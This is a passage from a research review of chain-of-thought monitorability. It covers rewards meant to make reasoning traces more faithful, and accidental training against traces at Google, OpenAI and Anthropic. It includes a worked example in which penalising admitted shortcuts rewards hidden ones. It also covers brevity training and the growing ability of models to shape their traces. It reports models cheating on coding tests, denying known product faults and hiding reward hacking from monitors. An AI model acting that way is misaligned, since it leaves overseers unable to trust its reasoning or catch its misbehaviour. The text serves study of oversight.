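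In practice, the trained models kept their reasoning, and removing copied answers from the traces changed the results little. In a coding experiment where copies were common, removing them reduced the share of cheating programs that the monitor caught only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The check is less thorough for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME because the researchers searched for the entire final response, including its formatting, so a trace containing "so the answer is H" would not have counted as a copy.

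The earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues tested what happens when the model knows about the reward. They trained gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, and one version of the prompt told it that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and estimated mutual information rose from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only 0.9% of responses, and the researchers conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference. The rise in copying suggests more caution, especially as coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. These runs did not include the limit on changes in meaning that *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds.

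### Admitting the same behaviour or changing it

The limit fixes what each trace leads to, but the model can still write different traces. A model that describes a general algorithm and then submits a lookup table can earn more reward in two ways. It can describe the lookup table and submit it as before, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can describe a general algorithm in the kind of trace that leads it to write one, which they call replacement. The reward does not favour either revelation, which makes the trace a better report of the same behaviour, or replacement, which changes the behaviour.

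Two experiments used the new reward to train models whose traces had become misleading through earlier training. One model cheated on coding tests. Its cheating rate fell from 86.3% of problems to 26.6%, and the share of cheats caught by a monitor rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The other model denied known faults in a company's products. Its denial rate fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials caught by the monitor rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

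Multiplying these rates shows how much each change reduced the number of cases that the monitor missed:

| Missed cases per 100 responses | Cheating on tests | Denying faults |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85 | 34 |
| If only the behaviour had changed | 26 | 15 |
| If only detection had improved | 54 | 4 |
| After training | 17 | 2 |

In the coding experiment, training helped mainly by making the model write useful traces more often. The starting model could already write correct code from such traces. Given the trained model's traces, it wrote correct programs for 47.6% of problems, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. The trained model solved 48.2% from the same traces the starting model was given.

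More revealing traces mattered more in the other experiment, though the two training runs ended about 22 points apart in how often the model denied faults. In both experiments the remaining misbehaviour became easier to detect. On the coding problems where both models cheated at least once, the monitor caught 37.8% of the trained model's cheats and under 2% of the starting model's. Longer traces can't explain this difference, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheats by a model that was rewarded for length and wrote traces about as long on average as the trained model's.

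Replacement may be the better outcome for safer behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that stops cheating has no cheating for its trace to reveal. The same problem arises with BCT, which made models ignore cues.

### Whether the answer depends more on the trace

Anwar and colleagues also looked for signs that the traces had become more faithful. Causal influence, measured with a version of Yu and colleagues' CIR score, rose nearly threefold in the product-fault experiment and sixfold in the coding experiment. A judge found that the output followed the plan in the trace in 78.6% of coding cases, up from 6.8%. These results are encouraging because the training rewarded neither measure, whereas the CIR reward in the *CRoS* comparison led to short, uninformative traces.

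Causal influence did not improve on the safety benchmarks, where the better predictions seem to have come from removing misleading statements. Before training, 68.8% of the partial HarmBench traces that led to safe answers contained a plan to comply with the request. Afterwards, 23.6% did, and the monitor's false-alarm rate had fallen from 54.1% to 24.0%. On the other two benchmarks, the share of traces with misleading plans fell by only 7 and 5 points. Anwar and colleagues cautiously interpret the change as greater faithfulness. They may be right, since a trace can truthfully report a decision that it did not cause, but the model may equally have learned to mention its refusal sooner.

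The evidence on what they call consequential reasoning is weaker still. They had models continue from successive points in a trace and looked for stretches that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In a trace about a runner who shouted at a couple with a pram, the number of continuations out of 50 that reached the trace's own verdict fell from 35 to 19 after one stretch and rose from 30 to 49 after another.

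The table shows the share of traces that contain at least one such stretch, with 95% intervals in brackets. In SCRUPLES, a collection of everyday moral disputes from an online forum, the cue pushes the model towards option B.

| Test and starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUPLES, no cue | 15.0% [8.0, 22.0] | 18.0% [11.0, 26.0] |
| SCRUPLES, cue | 24.0% [16.0, 33.0] | 32.0% [23.0, 41.0] |
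| GPQA-Diamond, original model | 41.9% [34.8, 49.0] | 45.5% [38.4, 52.5] |
| GPQA-Diamond, compressed model | 37.4% [30.8, 43.9] | 41.9% [34.8, 49.0] |

Every share rose, but every pair of intervals overlaps. On SCRUPLES, intervals for the change, which allow for both models having judged the same disputes, run from −3 to 10 points without the cue and from 0 to 16 with it. The traces there also became about twice as long, which gave each one more chances to contain a consequential stretch, and such stretches became a smaller share of the text. Only the compressed model rose on both measures. The cue test did not record whether the traces mentioned the cue, so it doesn't show whether this training helps models disclose it.

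### Alongside other rewards

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training. The earlier paper offers some related evidence, because it used the mutual-information reward at the same time as rewards for passing a task's checks and for satisfying a monitor. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the tasks had loopholes that they could exploit. A judge rated the coverage of the final traces out of 4:

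| Reward | Coding | Maths | Translating maths into formal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Adding mutual information greatly improved coverage on two of the tasks. On maths, the monitor's reward had already produced nearly all of the improvement. The mutual information reward also needed tuning for each model, and weighting it too heavily made some models write less correct code. These results show that the reward can protect a trace while the model is also trained on other rewards, but not what would happen if developers improved a model's traces first and then went back to rewarding only its answers.

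## When training makes the trace a worse account of the model

Anwar and colleagues trained the trace deliberately, but developers can also train it by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that earns the reward without doing the task properly, like the lookup tables in Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment.

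### Fewer admissions, more shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

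If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of the shortcuts themselves, these percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but someone who tracked only the terms in the traces would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

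A count of admissions can mislead in this way because it can fall either when the model takes fewer shortcuts or when it admits a smaller share of them. Admissions also became rarer after BCT, but mainly because the cues had stopped influencing the model. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on the trace, such as Google's check of the solutions.

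In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though two runs are a small experiment. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear reduction in monitorability. It could not rule out harder-to-measure effects and expects monitorability to decline under enough training pressure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts the analysis, and its author estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Anthropic's mistake affected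 about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

OpenAI's finding is compatible with Google's, because the effect of grading a trace should depend on what the grade rewards and how much it counts towards the total reward.

### When the two rewards conflict

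*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three relationships between the reward on a model's trace and the reward on its answer. In simple terms, the two rewards are aligned if the trace reward favours traces that help to produce highly rewarded answers. They are orthogonal if a response can earn either reward without affecting the other. They conflict if an accurate trace for a highly rewarded answer loses reward.

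Google's penalty appears to belong in the last group. Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model to solve properly, but a shortcut passes the tests and earns 1. A penalty removes 0.5 if the trace mentions the shortcut. With one response of each kind in the group, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Response | Reward for the answer alone | Advantage | Reward with the penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
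| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | +0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.22 |

Adding the penalty makes training reinforce only the unmentioned shortcut, instead of both shortcuts equally. Raising the penalty to 1 would not help, because the unmentioned shortcut would still get the highest reward. Better tests would help, because a shortcut that failed them would get no reward, whatever the trace contained.

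*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from Baker and colleagues (2025) that fits this analysis. When training penalised traces for revealing reward hacking, models hid their intent and kept hacking.

Hase and Potts's simulator reward is closer to orthogonal. It rewards a trace for helping a reader predict what the model would answer without the cue. If the professor is right, the model can follow the professor, admit it, and receive full reward for both trace and answer. If the professor is wrong, the model can reject the suggestion and explain why. It gains nothing in either case by leaving the professor out of the trace. The two rewards would conflict if a later stage of training penalized traces that admitted to deferring. Turpin and colleagues' faulty reward did not do this, so their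 results don't cover that case.

Such an analysis covers only incentives, and rewards that look compatible can still interfere during training, as REMUL's did when combining them lowered accuracy.

Evidence for the account's predictions about length rewards is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two studies of length penalties. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that such penalties would make traces less monitorable, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a set length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words.

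### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

A reward for brevity favors shorter traces regardless of their content, so its effect may depend on how many words an accurate account needs. Explaining a complex diagnosis could take thousands of tokens, while saying that a user's opinion changed the answer takes one sentence.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts each response off at a fixed length during training and rewards it if what remains is correct. Responses that are already short enough face no further pressure.
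- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus *α* × |target − actual length|.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares responses to the same problem. It adds *β* × [0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)] to the reward, except that a wrong answer can lose reward for length but never gain any for brevity.

With GLP, correct responses of 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens would have length scores of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. GLP keeps favoring shorter responses however short they all become, because some response in the group is always the longest.

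The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, three models that already wrote long traces, on 2,223 competition maths problems. They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and there were 15 combinations of model and setting in all. They tested faithfulness on Mayne and colleagues' seven datasets, none of which involve maths. They used the same group's NSG score, which measures how much a trace helps another model predict answers to similar cases.

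### Less predictable answers

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, including every setting on Qwen3-4B. The four exceptions were ThinkPrune on Olmo3-7B and three settings on Qwen3-8B. The table shows two of the exceptions and two of the larger falls. Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common answer.

| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | Consistency | NSG |
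|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 90.9% → 90.9% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 91.9% → 91.5% | 38.4% → 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 89.1% → 84.9% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 with the 512-token target | about 70% | 91.9% → 84.7% | 38.4% → 21.5% |

Changes in NSG correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Inconsistency limits how well any reader can predict a model, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit in the same way as Mayne and colleagues. A fall in the limit accounted for more than half the loss in eight of the 11 settings, but only about a quarter of the loss on Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets.

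In one dataset, the question is whether a patient has diabetes. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and in its traces it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients, and a quarter for patients with normal levels. In its traces, it still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

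It is uncertain whether the traces became less faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because glucose may still have been the main influence on each answer, with more randomness around it. But the trace had become a poor guide to what the model would do for the next patient, and a doctor relying on it would have no warning of that. On a bank marketing dataset, by contrast, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by around 20 points.

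The traces themselves caused a smaller loss of accuracy when the second question changed the model's answer. Even before training, traces made predictors two to three points less accurate on these cases. In one example, Olmo3-7B judged that a patient with low genetic risk did not have diabetes, and its trace based this on glucose rather than genetic risk. It gave the opposite answer for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk. All three predictors were right without the trace and wrong with it. In ten of the 15 settings, training for brevity lowered predictors' accuracy on such cases by a further three to eight points.

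### Whether shorter traces still disclose cues

Disclosure of cues was more robust than NSG. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked the models for advice on decisions, gave them information about the user's preferences, and had a monitor check the traces for signs that those preferences had influenced the advice. They scored the monitor with g-mean², the measure Xiong and colleagues used. The score never fell by more than 0.08 after training, although some traces became 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically began by summarizing the user's views and then related the answer to them.

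Cues in medical exam questions were harder to detect after heavy compression. These cues named a wrong option and claimed that colleagues favoured it or that doctors often chose it. In most settings g-mean² fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with the 512-token target reduced it by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

In one question, a patient develops a high temperature and rigid muscles after surgery and needs the drug dantrolene. The cue states that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B followed the cue before and after training. Its original trace gave the cue as the reason, but the shorter trace after training made a clinical argument for the same wrong drug. Among this model's responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the cue in 6% before training and 40% afterwards.

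Compression relative to the starting model predicted these losses better than absolute length did, with a correlation of 0.68. For example, Olmo3-7B with the shortest target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. At the extreme, this pattern agrees with Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction. But ThinkPrune, which most resembles their penalty on traces above a fixed length, did the least damage overall.

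The monitorability score also doesn't measure how often a cue changes the model's answer. Training for brevity did not make the models more sycophantic, but it made some of them more susceptible to the medical cues. After training with GLP, the claim about what doctors usually choose raised the probability that Olmo3-7B gave the cued answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. When cues change more answers, more answers need an explanation, so the number of silent errors can rise even if the score stays the same.

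These results come from models with four to eight billion parameters answering single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test long tasks with hidden objectives because even 32-billion-parameter models could not reliably complete them. Anwar and colleagues recovered part of what compression had removed, so its effects need not be permanent.

### What models can do without a trace

A model can also become harder to monitor when no reward depends on its trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect signs of this: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and its controllability, or how far it can deliberately shape its trace.

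Performance without a trace improved as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model is the version that exists after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four options each time. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and lower monitorability, and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers cannot easily avoid this effect.

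Some architectural changes had a similar effect. draganover points to looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so compute more before writing each word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Its earlier work was more reassuring. In March 2026, it found that controllability fell with more post-training, and its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. Controllability also differs between developers' models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater control over its trace than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

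OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and neither shows that a model misreports its reasoning. But OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly reports, based on its testing, that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

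Any training method that relies on a model needing its trace becomes more limited as the model gets better at answering without one. If a model can answer without its trace, rewarding a higher CIR score amounts to rewarding the model for doing worse when part of the trace is missing. The mutual-information reward also weakens, because if a model gives one of two answers 99% of the time, its traces can carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the answer. Traces can carry more information about programs and other long outputs, which can vary in many ways even when the model is sure how to solve the task.

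Viteri and colleagues' method of hiding the question doesn't avoid the problem, because a model can still work out the answer before it writes the trace. More capable models can do this on harder questions. Researchers can move to harder tasks, where models still need written steps, but they would need to retest successful methods on each new generation of models.

This problem affects methods that reward disclosure, such as VFT and CST, less than other methods, because a trace can accurately report an influence without having produced the answer. But they are more vulnerable to growing controllability, meaning models' increasing ability to shape their traces to suit a reader. As that ability grows, a convincing admission that a cue changed the answer becomes weaker evidence that it did, unless researchers also check what the model does when they remove the cue.
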